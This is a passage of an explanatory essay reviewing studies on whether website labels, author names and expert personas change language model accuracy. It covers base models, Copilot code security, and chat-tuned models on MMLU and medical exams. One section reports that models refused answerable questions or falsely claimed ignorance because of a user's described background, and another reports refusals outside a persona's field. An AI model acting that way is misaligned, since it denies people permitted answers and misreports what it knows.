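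They then put a website name in front of the test questions. For each task they made up a name that sounded suitable, such as factquizmaster.com for a set of science questions and testprepportal.com for MMLU, and they didn't try out several names to find the best one. Each question also had five solved examples in front of it. These were the average scores:

| Model | No website name | With a suitable website name |
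|---|---|---|
| Ordinary base model | 55.7 | 55.8 |
| Model trained with website names | 56.7 | 57.2 |

The ordinary model's gain of 0.1 points is the size of the noise, since the average score varied by about that much when Gao and colleagues repeated the last part of its training on different data. The model trained with website names gained 0.5 points, which is small but probably real. On MMLU, neither model's score changed.

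The largest effects appeared when the prompt had no solved examples. This zero-shot test covered only the model trained with website names and used two real sites, the trivia site Fact Monster and 4chan, an anonymous message board known for offensive posts.

| Prefix | ARC-Easy | ARC-Challenge | CommonsenseQA | OpenBookQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 69.6 | 43.2 | 54.7 | 48.4 |
| boards.4chan.org | 66.7 | 41.1 | 53.6 | 47.8 |
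| www.factmonster.com | 70.7 | 45.7 | 60.9 | 52.4 |

CommonsenseQA tests everyday common sense, and the other three tasks are sets of school science questions. On CommonsenseQA, naming Fact Monster raised the score by 6.2 points and naming 4chan lowered it by 1.1, a difference of 7.3 points. (The paper's introduction attributes a gain of about 6 points to the invented factquizmaster.com, but the results list it under Fact Monster.) All eight changes go in the direction that the author mixture predicts. Chance could explain some of the losses from 4chan, because each task had 1,000 questions and 1.1 points is 11 questions.

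The larger gains for the zero-shot prompts fit the idea that solved examples already carry evidence about the source. They also raise the same doubt as the GPT-3 translation test, because "Fact Monster" suggests both that the writer is probably right and that the text is probably a quiz. A careful control would have used a quiz site known for wrong answers, or a serious site unrelated to quizzes. Without such a control, some of the 6.2 points could come from task location rather than the implied author.

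The ordinary model did respond to a website name in another test. Gao and colleagues had both models write 4,096 passages without a question or topic, and used a classifier to score how toxic the passages were. Starting the text with en.wikipedia.org lowered the average toxicity for both models, but more for the model that had trained with website names. With no other text to indicate the author, a website name adds much more information than it does in a prompt with five examples and a question. Ordinary web text also mentions Wikipedia constantly, so the ordinary model could learn about it in training, unlike a site that Gao and colleagues had just invented.

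Their other experiments make it harder to say what the addresses do during training. They replaced each site's address with a different random string, and the resulting model scored 56.7%, the same as with real addresses. Knowing which documents came from the same site was apparently enough for the model to learn from the text. But that doesn't explain why an invented address like factquizmaster.com would help at test time, when the model has to generalise from the words in the address.

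### What changes when a model trains with labels

The gap between the two models in Gao and colleagues' tests may mean that training with labels makes a model unusually responsive. Higuchi and colleagues studied this with artificial text, where they knew the source of every sequence. They built 32 grammars by combining two versions of the rules at each of five levels, and trained small networks to predict the next symbol. For some networks, half of the training sequences began with labels naming the rules used at one, three or all five levels. The others had no labels and had to infer the grammar from the symbols.

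On average, the networks predicted the next symbol equally well in tests without labels. They differed greatly in what they could do with a short prompt. Higuchi and colleagues gave each network the first few symbols of a sequence, let it write the rest, and checked whether the result was grammatical:

| Levels labelled in training | 5 symbols in the prompt | 10 symbols | 25 symbols |
|---|---|---|---|
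| None | 81.0% | 83.4% | 81.6% |
| One | 80.2% | 82.0% | 88.4% |
| Three | 7.2% | 88.4% | 87.8% |
| Five | 0.0% | 74.0% | 83.0% |

After five symbols, the networks trained with three or five labels produced almost nothing grammatical, and probes of their activations identified the grammar no better than chance. After 25 symbols, the same networks did as well as the network trained without labels, or better. Higuchi and colleagues explain this with a version of the mixture formula that includes the label. A network trained with labels gets better at predicting text when given the label, but worse at inferring the label from the text, because the label was often provided in training.

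Results from a model trained with source labels don't carry over directly to expert prompts for a base model such as GPT-3. The labelled model relies on the label, so naming a website has a large effect. An ordinary base model had to infer the source from the text throughout training, and may treat an unfamiliar heading as just another line. The ordinary model tested by Gao and colleagues behaved this way, at least on questions.

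In *URLs Help, Topics Guide*, Fan, Sabolčec and Jaggi (2025) trained separate models, each with 1.5 billion parameters, on real web text labelled with its full web address, its topic and format (for instance, a health topic in a knowledge article), or a quality score of up to 5 for educational value. They then added a matching label to the test questions, again with five solved examples. The label raised the average over nine tasks from 47.8 to 48.3 for the model trained with addresses, from 46.7 to 47.5 for the one with topics and formats, and from 46.6 to 47.0 for the one with quality scores.

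The quality score is the closest of these to an expert prompt, since "Quality Score: 5" means little except that the text is good, and it added the least. Most of its benefit came from CommonsenseQA, where it raised the score from 41.0 to 44.3, but a model trained without labels scored 45.1. The label therefore recovered only some of what the model had lost by training with labels. Fan and colleagues also tried to reproduce the method of Gao and colleagues and found no advantage, with an average of 46.7 for both that model and the ordinary one. They note that their training data and test software were different, which could explain the failure. If so, even the modest gains from website names depend on the setup.

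They also tested whether labels could steer an ordinary model, trained without them. GPT-4o, a chat-tuned model from OpenAI, rated continuations of 50 history prompts on a scale from 1 to 10. Putting the address of the Encyclopaedia Britannica in front raised the ordinary model's average from 4.88 to 5.60, and a label for history articles raised it from 5.19 to 5.95. These gains are weak evidence that the model responded to an author cue, because they are not much larger than the variation between runs. Without any label, its average ranged from 4.88 to 5.52 across three sets of runs on these prompts. On health prompts, the same kinds of label changed its ratings by less than 0.2, sometimes downwards.

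Fan and colleagues then exaggerated the effect of a label, which shows clearly what a cue does to a prediction. For each possible next token x, they computed

P(x | no label) × (P(x | label) / P(x | no label))^γ

The fraction is how much the label favours that token. With γ = 1 the formula gives the ordinary prediction with the label, and a larger γ strengthens the label's effect. They asked one of their models to complete "Julius Caesar was assassinated because", with a label for a personal blog about fashion and beauty. At γ = 1, the model correctly wrote that the assassins feared he would threaten their power, then drifted into Roman clothing. At γ = 2 it blamed Caesar's taste in makeup, and at γ = 4 his excessive jewellery.

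The fashion blogger's explanation is clearly worse than the historian's, though the network's stored knowledge of Caesar was the same for both. At its natural strength, the label mostly changed the topic. The model stopped giving the right answer only when the label's effect was artificially exaggerated, which seems typical for questions whose answer most writers know.

### Names, bugs and misconceptions in the GPT-3 era

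The earliest tests of author cues used GPT-3 and its relatives, and at least one directly tested the effect of naming a skilled person. In 2021, security researchers examined GitHub Copilot, a code-completion tool that ran on Codex, a version of GPT-3 that OpenAI had trained further on public code. They gave Copilot part of a Python web program and had it write a function that removes an email address from every mailing list in a database. A careless version of this function is open to SQL injection, an attack in which somebody types database commands into a form. The researchers collected up to 25 usable completions for each prompt and counted the vulnerable ones.

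| Change to the prompt | Usable completions | Vulnerable |
|---|---|---|
| None | 25 | 6 |
| Author given as Andrey Petrov | 25 | 4 |
| Author given as one of the researchers | 24 | 11 |
| Tabs in place of spaces | 25 | 9 |
| "delete" in place of "remove" in a comment | 25 | 9 |
| "in a secure manner" added to a comment | 25 | 10 |
| Words misspelled throughout | 23 | 13 |
| A secure database function added above | 18 | 0 |
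| A vulnerable database function added above | 18 | 17 |

Andrey Petrov is the lead author of urllib3, then the most popular add-on library for Python. The researchers chose him because many people check code that popular for security errors. Naming him as the author reduced the vulnerable completions from 6 to 4, as they had predicted. But with 25 completions, chance alone would produce a difference of two, and changes unrelated to security, such as using tabs or a synonym, moved the count by three. Naming one of the researchers nearly doubled the number of vulnerable completions. The test can't show that a famous name does nothing, but it gives no good reason to believe that such a name helps.

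The code already in the file mattered far more. None of the 18 completions was vulnerable when the function above the gap was secure, and 17 of 18 were when it was vulnerable. The mixture easily accounts for this, since a programmer who wrote one insecure query probably wrote the next one the same way, and a query is much better evidence of how the programmer writes queries than a name is. But a model that only copied the pattern of the last query, without representing a programmer, would produce the same result.

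OpenAI's researchers reported a related effect in their 2021 paper on Codex. When the code in the prompt contained subtle bugs, Codex wrote worse code than it could have, even if the prompt also told it to write correct code. The gap grew with model size. A larger model predicts better, and if the code so far looks like the work of somebody who makes mistakes, better prediction means more mistakes. As with Karvonen's random openings, the prompt kept the model from using ability it had. This kind of evidence supports the mixture much better than tests of names and titles do, but it mostly shows prompts making a model worse.

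The most relevant test for factual answers is TruthfulQA, a set of questions that tempt people to repeat popular misconceptions. Stephanie Lin, Jacob Hilton and Owain Evans published it in 2021 and tried it on GPT-3 with several prompts. Their "helpful" prompt told a Professor Smith to take each question literally, avoid common myths and reply that he had no comment unless he was certain. With this prompt, the largest GPT-3 answered 58% of the questions truthfully, the best result of any model they tested, while people managed 94%. A "harmful" prompt told Professor Smith to answer as if the person asking believed in the occult, and it made GPT-3 less truthful.

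An author cue should raise scores most on questions about common misconceptions, because the popular answer is wrong and a better-informed author is more likely to give the right one. GPT-3's answers on TruthfulQA did change strongly with the prompt. However, the helpful prompt could also raise the score by inviting the model to answer "no comment", which TruthfulQA counts as truthful. Both prompts featured a professor and differed in the instruction he had received, so the professor's presence can't explain the difference in results.

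## Controlled tests of expert prompts on chat-tuned models

Telling a chat-tuned model "You are a lawyer" gives it an author cue, and its effect on accuracy is easy to test. A researcher asks the model questions with known answers, with and without the persona, and compares the scores. Luz de Araujo and colleagues reviewed 21 papers that used personas to improve performance and criticised several for not testing the model without a persona. Fifteen of the 21 tested only OpenAI's models.

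### The test of 162 roles

Zheng and colleagues tested 162 roles, including occupations (mathematician, surgeon, blacksmith), relationships (colleague, mother-in-law) and AI systems ("Medical Diagnostic AI"). They put each role into four sentences. Two gave the role to the model ("You are a lawyer" and "Imagine you are a lawyer"), and two gave it to the model's audience ("You are talking to a lawyer" and "Imagine you are talking to a lawyer"). For most models, the role sentence went in the system prompt, and the user's message contained an MMLU question and an instruction to reply with only the option number. The control used the same user message with no role. With 2,410 questions, each model gave about 1.56 million answers.

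The study lists nine models from four families (Flan-T5, Llama 3, Mistral and Qwen2.5) and gives separate results for six. All were instruction-tuned, but Flan-T5 was trained on collections of tasks and not on human preferences, so it is an assistant only in a loose sense.

To compare the roles, they fitted a mixed-effects regression, which in simplified form is

accuracy = β₀ + β(role) + u(model) + error

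β₀ is the accuracy without a role, and β(role) is what each role adds or subtracts. The term u(model) lets overall accuracy vary by model, so that differences between strong and weak models don't affect the comparison between roles. None of the 162 roles significantly improved accuracy. Llama-3-70B showed more negative effects than the other models, while Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen2.5-72B hardly responded to roles at all. Size doesn't explain this difference, since the larger Qwen model is about ten times the size of the smaller one.

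Roles that matched the subject of the question, such as a physicist for a physics question, did better than roles that didn't, but the coefficient was only 0.004. That is 0.4 percentage points, or about ten questions out of 2,410. Because this compares matching roles only with other roles, a matching role may still do no better than no role.

The first version of the same study, *Is "A Helpful Assistant" the Best Role for Large Language Models?* (2023), reached the opposite conclusion, reporting that roles improved performance by at least 20% over the control. It tested only Flan-T5, a small Llama 2 chat model and a very small instruction-tuned model called OPT-IML. It also gave Llama 2 its questions in a generic format beginning "Below is an instruction that describes a task" instead of the format used in its chat tuning. The bare question may have scored badly for that reason, and then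 almost any extra context could have helped, much as almost any clear prompt beat GPT-3's quiz question. The revision changed both the models and the prompt format, so it's hard to say which change removed the gain.

### How small an effect the test could detect

For a score of 70% on 2,410 questions, the standard error is √(0.7 × 0.3 / 2410), or about 0.9 percentage points. A comparison between a role and the control can be more precise than that because the model answers the same questions under both prompts. Questions it gets right under both, or wrong under both, cancel out. If d is the share of questions it gets right under only one of the prompts, and n is the number of questions, the standard error of the difference is roughly √(d/n).

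If a role changes whether the answer is right on 10% of the questions, the standard error of the difference in accuracy is about 0.64 points. A difference must then exceed about 1.3 points to be significant at the 5% level. A test has an 80% chance of detecting a real effect only if the effect is at least about 1.8 points (2.8 standard errors). The regression can detect smaller effects than a test on one model because it pools several models and templates. It would be reasonable to conclude that none of these roles adds two or three points in general. A half-point gain from some of them would be easy to miss, but it would also be of little use.

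The test doesn't cover longer prompts. "You are a lawyer" only names an occupation, while prompting guides often recommend a paragraph on the expert's training, habits and standards. Hu and colleagues tried a long description, and it lowered the MMLU score more than a short one did. The test also leaves out open-ended work, such as explaining a contract.

### Why the best role for each question looks so good

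Zheng and colleagues also tested what would happen if someone could choose the best role for every question. After seeing the answers, they picked the role that did best on each question and combined the results, which raised accuracy a lot. This appears to support expert prompts, since it seems to mean that the right expert exists for most questions and the user only has to find it.

Choosing the best role for each question requires the answer key, and a selector that has the answer key can score well by luck, because its choice counts as correct whenever any of the roles got the question right. If each of ten independent tries is right 30% of the time, the chance that all ten fail is 0.7¹⁰, or about 3%, so at least one is right 97% of the time. An "expert selector" working from the answer key would therefore appear to raise a model's accuracy from 30% to 97%, even though no try is better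 than any other.

Real answers from one model aren't independent across roles, because a model that answers a question correctly in one role will usually do so in the others. An invented example that allows for this still gives the same pattern. In it, the model answers 60% of the questions correctly in every role and 20% wrongly in every role. On the remaining 20%, slight differences in wording between roles give each role a 50% chance of answering correctly. Every role then scores about 70%, but picking the best of the 162 roles for each question scores 80%, since at least one role is almost certain to answer each of these remaining questions correctly.

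In this example, any method that chooses a role without seeing the answers will score 70%, because nothing in the question predicts which role will do best. Zheng and colleagues got a similar result from real selection methods. They tried choosing the role whose wording was most similar to the question, training a classifier to identify the subject and then using a matching role, training a classifier to predict the best role directly, and letting the model choose. These methods often did no better than a random choice. In the first version of the study, the subject classifier was right 78.1% of the time, so misjudged subjects are unlikely to be the main problem. Even a perfect subject classifier could gain little when a matching role adds only 0.4 points.

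There is another possible explanation, which is that some roles really do suit some questions and the selection methods were too crude to find the pattern. The existing data could go some way towards settling this. Zheng and colleagues had each role in more than one sentence, so they could pick the best role for a question using the answers to "You are a physicist" and then score that role on the answers to "Imagine you are a physicist". A real advantage would carry over to the second sentence, and a lucky coin toss mostly wouldn't. (Some would, because the word "physicist" is in both sentences. Rewording the question or shuffling the options would make the check stricter.)

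### Whether the expertise moves the score

An expert prompt may change a score for reasons unrelated to expertise, because adding any sentence to a prompt can change some of the answers. In *Helpful assistant or fruitful facilitator?*, Luz de Araujo and Roth (2024) controlled for this with 30 paraphrases of "helpful assistant" written by GPT-4. They compared these with 162 personas (not the same 162 that Zheng and colleagues used) and with no persona, on seven chat-tuned models including GPT-4 and GPT-3.5. Scores varied much more across the personas than across the paraphrases, so models respond to who the persona is as well as to the presence of an extra sentence.

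For experts, they averaged the MMLU scores over the models and ranked all 193 conditions, with 1 as the best. The ranks in brackets belong to the best single persona in a group:

| Subject | No persona, on that subject | Matching personas, on that subject | Matching personas, on all of MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Law | 2 | 4 (1) | 75 (64) |
| Computer science | 22 | 22.7 (5) | 60.3 (37) |
| Psychology | 3 | 1 | 56 |
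| Health | 1 | 58.6 (4) | 90.6 (32) |

Over the whole of MMLU, the plain model, with no persona, ranked first of the 193 options. Expert personas did much better on their own subject than elsewhere, so the models responded to the specialism, but even there they mostly only matched the plain model. The best legal persona and the best technology persona beat it, but picking the best of a group afterwards favours the group, for the reason given above. Psychology is the only win free of this bias, because it had only one matching persona. The eleven health personas, which included a doctor, a veterinarian and an orthodontist, ranked on average far below the plain model on health questions. Ranks also don't show the size of the gaps, and neighbouring ranks may be only a few hundredths of a point apart.

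Some personas with no special knowledge did very well on TruthfulQA, a set of questions about popular misconceptions. "Asexual person" and "person of atheism belief" were among the top ten personas for every model. The atheist makes sense as an author cue, since some of the questions are about superstitions, which an atheist is perhaps less likely to endorse. It is hard to find a similar explanation for the asexual person. With GPT-3.5, the best persona on TruthfulQA ("asexual person") scored 38.56 points higher than the worst ("person with fascism ideology"). GPT-4 varied least across personas, with an average gap of 4.58 points over the study's three question sets.

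Luz de Araujo and colleagues followed this up in 2025 with a test that compared relevant and irrelevant details in prompts. Some prompts named an expert in the subject. Others gave the model one of twelve names ("Your name is Gustavo") or one of six favourite colours, neither of which should affect a chemistry answer. They tested nine open models on 21,575 questions.

Irrelevant names or colours made a significant difference on 14% to 59% of the tasks, depending on the model. They usually lowered scores, and the largest drops were almost 30 points. These figures overstate the problem somewhat, because Luz de Araujo and colleagues used the worst name or colour on each task. If each comparison has a 2.5% chance of a false loss, taking the worst of six harmless sentences will produce a "significant" loss on up to 14% of tasks by chance. But 59% is far above that, and the names and colours still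 lowered scores in a regression that used all of them.

The same regression gives the clearest estimate of how much the persona's expertise matters. A plain expert prompt such as "You are an expert in biology" had a positive effect too small to be significant. Moving from an unrelated expert to a related one, or from a related one to an exact match, added 0.2 points. Moving from an unrelated expert to an exact match therefore added 0.4 points, the same as the difference Zheng and colleagues found between matching roles and the rest. The agreement is partly luck, since the studies used different questions and definitions, but it is a good indication of the size of the effect. One explanation that fits both studies is that adding a persona sentence slightly lowers accuracy, and relevant expertise roughly makes up the loss.

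More specific expert personas did better. For each question, Luz de Araujo and colleagues used Gemma-2-27B to write a broad expert persona ("history"), a focused one ("ancient history") and a niche one ("Minoan civilization"). Each increase in specificity added 0.8 points, and the focused and niche experts scored significantly higher than using no persona. Focused experts improved Llama-3.1-70B's performance on 37% of the tasks and never made it significantly worse. But the niche experts that Gemma-2-27B wrote hurt its own performance on 22% of the tasks and helped on half as many.

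This is the best evidence in these tests that expert prompts can raise accuracy. But Gemma had read the question before it wrote the expert, so the prompt also contained a second model's description of the question's topic. For one mathematics problem, the niche expert specialized in "properties of the ceiling function", which is close to a hint. The control would be a prompt with the same information and no expert, such as "This question is about the properties of the ceiling function."

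The effect of expert personas also depended on the subject. They helped or made no difference on history for all nine models, and they hurt or made no difference on physics and engineering. Telling models that irrelevant attributes shouldn't affect their answers made the smaller ones worse, but it made the two largest, with 70 billion parameters or more, less sensitive to names and colours.

### Doctors on medical exams

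Expert prompts seem most natural in medicine, but tests there have found some of the smallest effects. *Dissecting Role Cognition in Medical LLMs via Neuronal Ablation* (Liang, Lai and colleagues, 2025) tested six models on medical exam questions under seven clinical roles. It compared these with a neutral request for the most appropriate answer and with a meaningless control sentence, "This is a sentence." On two of the three question sets, scores under the doctor roles, the neutral request and the control sentence differed by less than two points, and on the third they barely differed. Most of the differences were not statistically significant.

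The roles also had no sensible order of seniority. These are the percentages of correct answers on MedQA, which draws on the United States medical licensing exam:

| Model | Medical student | Resident | Expert doctor | Surgeon |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-72B | 72.3 | 70.5 | 70.7 | 70.1 |
| GPT-4o | 80.2 | 78.2 | 78.2 | 79.4 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 89.4 | 89.0 | 89.8 | 88.8 |

The student persona scored higher than the expert doctor persona on two of the three models. With 1,273 questions, the standard error of each score is around one point, so these orderings are probably noise. DeepSeek-R1's scores barely changed between prompts. It is a reasoning model, so it works through a problem at length before it answers, whatever the prompt says.

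Small models can do much worse than that. *Prompt Sensitivity and Answer Consistency of Small Open-Source Language Models* (2026) tested five of them on three sets of clinical questions. Telling the model to respond as a practising physician gave consistently lower scores than the other prompt styles. The largest drop was Phi-3 Mini's on MedQA, from 48.0% with a direct question to 26.5% as a physician. The prompt didn't erase what the model knew, so a score that close to guessing suggests another kind of failure. The model may have written in character without choosing an option, for example, or chosen one in a form that the scoring program couldn't read. GPT-3's translation score fell for a comparable reason when it wrote more French.

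### Trivia, and the age of the models

Khan, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) report the most favourable recent results in *A Large-Scale Evaluation of Role-Enhanced Zero-Shot Chain-of-Thought Prompting*. They tested 20 models on seven question sets, using prompts that combined an expert role with an instruction to think step by step. The largest gains were in mathematics, where the step-by-step instruction could be responsible. Of the seven sets, TriviaQA best measures recall.

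On TriviaQA, the expert prompt beat the better of two baselines (the plain question, and the question with "Let's think step by step") for 14 of the 20 models. The median gain was half a percentage point. GPT-4.1 went from 86.4% to 87.4% and GPT-4o from 87.0% to 87.1%. Gemma3-12B had the largest gain, 7.4 points, and Mistral-7B had the largest loss, also 7.4 points.

Khan and colleagues report only the best role and prompt position for each model, so part of any gain again comes from selection. They tested each open model with six role prompts (two roles in three positions) and two baselines. If all eight prompts were equally good, and any two differed in correctness on 10% of 1,000 questions, the best of the six role prompts would still beat the better baseline by about half a percentage point on average. Khan and colleagues ran no paired significance tests, and they advise against treating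 small gains as proof that the method is better.

They also tried the role without the instruction to reason, on six models. TriviaQA scores rose for all six, by 0.8 to 4.5 points. This is stronger evidence, although these were again the roles and positions that had already done best. Besides assigning a role, the prompt told the model to use its knowledge as an expert to answer the question. Replacing the expert with a politician lowered the score by one to four points on five models and by 20 on the sixth, so the wrong role seems to lower scores more than the right one raises them.

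Some of the swings in their results can't reflect knowledge. On OpenBookQA, a set of school science questions, Gemma3-12B scored 85.4% when asked plainly and 32.8% after the words "Let's think step by step". The scoring program looked for the first text in the reply that resembled an answer, such as a capital letter from A to E, so it could easily misread a long reply. An expert prompt could therefore raise or lower a score by many points just by changing how the model laid out its answer.

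The newest models in these tests, GPT-4.1 and DeepSeek-R1, date from the first half of 2025 and are far less capable than the strongest systems of late 2026. No published recall test of expert prompts seems to cover those later systems. Khan and colleagues excluded reasoning models and list them as an open question, so for now the evidence on such models is mainly DeepSeek-R1's flat results on medical exams. The trend with capability is also too unclear to extrapolate. GPT-4 was less sensitive to personas than weaker models, but Llama-3-70B had more negative effects than smaller models, and Luz de Araujo and colleagues found that larger models gained more from expert personas written for the specific question.

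Accuracy tests also leave out the main use of expert prompts, which is work that has no answer key. *How Persona Conditioning Changes Open-Ended Task Execution* (2026) criticizes the tests for this and instead examines personas that real users attached to substantial tasks. *When Does Persona Prompting Actually Help?* (2026) tested 38 expert roles on 1,140 open-ended questions and found only a small difference overall. The answers seemed more expert but were harder to read. That benchmark was synthetic, so it may not resemble what users ask either.

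### The missing comparison with base models

These tests show that expert prompts add little accuracy to chat-tuned models. To show that chat tuning is the reason, an experiment would have to give the same expert prompt to a base model and its chat-tuned version and compare the gains. No published experiment seems to have done this, so contrasting GPT-3's reported gains with today's null results compares different models and tasks, under very different standards of evidence.

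The closest test measures whether models stay in character. *Spotting Out-of-Character Behavior* (2025) compares the base and chat-tuned versions of Llama-3-8B, scoring how well their sentences fit an assigned persona on a scale from 0 to 1. The base model scored 0.41 and the chat-tuned model 0.65. The chat-tuned model was also more consistent within a single text, scoring 0.70 against 0.60. So chat tuning made this model better at acting out a description. Hu and colleagues found something similar across six tuned models. Those that developers had optimised more heavily to follow system prompts lost more accuracy on MMLU under an expert persona. Expert prompts therefore probably fail for some reason other than chat-tuned models ignoring them, at least outside the Qwen family.

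A direct test should give the base and chat-tuned models both the instruction "You are an expert in chemistry" and, separately, a passage in which a chemist is about to answer. Neither prompt should include solved examples. Researchers could score each model by the answer option it gives the highest probability, so that a base model wouldn't lose points for rambling. They would also need one control prompt that names the subject without mentioning an expert and another that features an irrelevant person.

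The test measures how much more the base model gains from the expert prompt than the chat-tuned model does. Because this combines two differences, its standard error is larger, about 0.9 points on 2,410 questions under the same assumption as before, and the test would reliably detect only a gap of 2.5 points or more. With MMLU's full set of about 14,000 questions, it would reliably detect a gap of roughly one point. Anyone can download both versions of Meta's Llama-3-8B, so the experiment would cost very little.

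## Whether assistant training already selects a competent speaker

Expert prompts may add little to a chat-tuned model because it already speaks by default as a careful, well-informed assistant. That assistant may be about as competent as the network can be. If this ceiling explanation is right, a prompt to act as a non-expert could still make the model's answers much worse.

### How tuning could produce a ceiling

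In the invented author-mixture example, experts were right 90% of the time, average authors 60% and careless authors 30%. A base model given only a question weighted these groups 0.1, 0.6 and 0.3, respectively.

Suppose the prompt also contains ten earlier questions, each with a correct answer. An expert is 1.5 times as likely as an average author to get a question right, so the ten right answers multiply the expert's weight by 1.5¹⁰, or about 58, relative to the average author's. They multiply the careless author's by 0.5¹⁰, or about 0.001. After rescaling, the expert has a weight of 0.91, the average author 0.09, and the careless author almost nothing.

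Chat tuning supplies far more evidence of this kind. OpenAI's contractors wrote good replies to thousands of prompts, and a model can predict such replies better if it expects a competent writer. Training stores that expectation in the parameters, so it no longer depends on the prompt. (Gradient descent is not the same as applying Bayes' rule, so the arithmetic only illustrates how quickly good examples could shift the weights.) Training on feedback pushes in the same direction wherever the contractors can tell a right answer from a wrong one. Where they can't, as with some specialist questions, they may reward answers that merely sound right, and a real expert might still have something to add.

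Suppose tuning leaves the weights at 0.9, 0.09 and 0.01. The table compares this assistant with the base model under several cues. The three multipliers apply to the expert, the average author and the careless author, in that order.

| Cue | Multipliers | Accuracy with base-model weights | Accuracy with assistant weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1, 1, 1 | 54% | 87% |
| Expert | 8, 1, 0.5 | 73% | 90% |
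| Novice | 0.5, 1, 8 | 37% | 78% |
| Extreme novice | 0.01, 1, 8 | 36% | 48% |

The same expert cue as before adds 19 points for the base model and 3 for the assistant. Even a cue that put all the weight on the expert could add only 3.3 points for the assistant, because the network's imitation of an expert is right 90% of the time. A cue that put all the weight on the careless author would lower the assistant's accuracy by 57 points.

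Multiple-choice tests usually count only the most probable option, which makes the effect of a mild cue even smaller. In the earlier example of a popular myth, the base model chose the myth until the expert cue corrected it. With the assistant's weights, the true answer already has a probability of 0.84 without any cue, so the expert cue can't change the score. The novice cue lowers the probability to 0.71, and the model still answers correctly. The extreme novice cue lowers it to 0.24 and raises the myth to 0.66. If the ceiling explanation is right, a slightly ignorant persona may not affect a test score, while a very ignorant one lowers it a lot.

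### Choosing the speaker or correcting the answer

Tuning could produce a ceiling by changing either of two factors in the mixture formula: the weight on each author, or the chance that a given author would write the correct answer.

In the speaker version of the explanation, tuning changes only the weight given to each kind of author. The network will still produce an average or careless author's answers if the prompt makes such an author likely enough. In the answer version, tuning changes what the network writes for every author, so that it answers correctly whoever is speaking. If all three kinds of author in the example were right 87% of the time, accuracy would be 87% under every persona, including a toddler.

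Both versions predict that an expert prompt helps a chat-tuned model little and a base model more, so results on expert prompts can't show which version is right. They differ on personas of people who know very little, which should lower accuracy if the speaker version is right but not if the answer version is.

The two versions can be true to different degrees. Developers now train models with reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers, which probably improves the network's reasoning as well as its choice of speaker. If a developer ran that training under many different personas and rewarded only correct answers, it would directly train the model to fit the answer version.

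### Novices, children and toddlers

Early evidence comes from *In-Context Impersonation Reveals Large Language Models' Strengths and Biases* (Salewski, Alaniz and colleagues, 2023), which tested ChatGPT and Vicuna-13B, a chat-tuned version of LLaMA, using personas introduced with phrases such as "If you were a 4-year-old". In one task, Vicuna chose between two slot machines with different average payouts over ten turns, with its winnings shown after each turn. It won more as the persona's age rose from 2 to 20, but further increases up to 60 made no significant difference.

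In another task, the models described types of car or bird in 45 words without naming them, and an image classifier tried to match photographs to the descriptions. With ChatGPT's descriptions of 196 types of car, the classifier's accuracy was about 4% when the persona was two years old and 54.9% when it was twenty. The two-year-old persona described sounds, the shapes of the wheels and the feeling of riding in the car. ChatGPT clearly knew more than that, because it gave identifying details as a twenty-year-old. This fits the speaker version, in which the network keeps its knowledge but writes as a less informed author would.

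The result is less informative than it looks, because a model that describes a car badly when asked to answer as a toddler is following the prompt. Salewski and colleagues also compared the ages with one another, so the gap between the two-year-old and twenty-year-old personas doesn't show how either compares with the assistant's description without a persona.

Their MMLU test has the same problem. Experts in the question's subject scored higher than experts in related subjects, who scored higher than experts in unrelated ones. But the "neutral" condition also used personas: a student, an average student, a person and an average person. The test therefore doesn't show that a relevant expert persona beats no persona. With ChatGPT, the neutral personas did about as well as experts in related subjects. If the persona's expertise strongly affected accuracy, an average person should have done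 worse than those experts.

*Prompting Science Report 4* (Basil, Shapiro and colleagues, 2025) is a more recent and harder test. It used six models and hundreds of graduate-level questions in science, engineering and law, according to *Stop Telling AI Who to Be*, Wharton's summary for business readers. Expert personas made no difference in the vast majority of cases, with Gemini 2.0 Flash a notable exception. Personas with little knowledge (a layperson, a young child and a toddler) often lowered accuracy. Basil and colleagues describe these results as gains and losses, which implies a comparison with a prompt that had no such persona. The results match the speaker version's prediction that a better speaker would help little and a worse one could hurt.

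Three other studies did compare personas with a plain prompt, though none tests ignorance as directly as a toddler persona does. *Exploring the Impact of Occupational Personas on Domain-Specific QA* (2025) tested 18 personas on college biology, chemistry and physics questions from MMLU. An artist persona sometimes lowered the accuracy of GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model. An artist is a poor match for physics questions but isn't ignorant in general. Each subject has only about 100 to 150 questions, so an occasional drop could also be due to chance.

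In *Can LLMs Really Understand Item Difficulty Levels?* (2026), models rated exam questions as easy, medium or hard, either with no persona or as a weak, average or good student. The effects were mixed and mostly small. The largest reported change was an improvement in GPT-4.1's F1 score on hard questions, from 0.189 with no persona to 0.575 as a weak student. This score combines the share of hard questions the model found with how often it was right when it called a question hard. A weak student finds more questions hard, so the persona may have helped by making the model more likely to use that label. A low-ability persona therefore doesn't have to make a model worse at everything, and may give it a point of view that suits the task.

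The last of the three changed the description of the person asking. *Who's Asking?* (2025) compared models' answers to factual questions with and without a description of the user's background. The analysis covered 2,000 cases in which a background unrelated to the question changed whether the answer was correct. In 868 of them, the model claimed not to know something it had answered without the description. In 229, it withheld the answer because of what it inferred about the user's intentions. A user described as a skilled safecracker was likely to get refusals even on unrelated questions. One suggested reason is that people often use personas to assign the model a role, so a model may treat a description of the user as a description of itself and decline to answer as an unqualified character would.

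Refusals complicate the test of the two versions. In Basil and colleagues' test, Gemini 2.5 Flash also refused some questions it could otherwise answer because they were outside its assigned expert's field. A refusal scores zero, like a wrong answer, but it doesn't show that the network is now predicting a badly informed author's mistakes. The probability the model gives to each answer option would be a better measure. If the right option remained the most probable under the toddler persona, the persona would have changed only whether the model gave that answer.

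These results count against the strict answer version, because personas can keep a chat-tuned model from giving answers it has available. They fit the speaker version reasonably well, including its prediction about mild cues. On the medical exams, scores were about the same with a medical student persona, an expert doctor persona and a neutral request. A medical student is only slightly less likely than a doctor to answer an exam question correctly, so there was little reason for the score to fall.

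### The assistant as a default inside the network

The ceiling explanation depends on a chat-tuned model having a default speaker and on experts resembling it. Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026), in *The Assistant Axis*, examined both points in three open chat-tuned models, Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B. They had each model play 275 characters, ranging from lawyers and editors to ghosts and jesters. Each character answered 240 questions under five system prompts, for 1,200 answers per character. They discarded answers in which another model judged that the character didn't come through. They then averaged the network's activations over the remaining answers to get one vector per character, and did the same for answers the model gave as itself.

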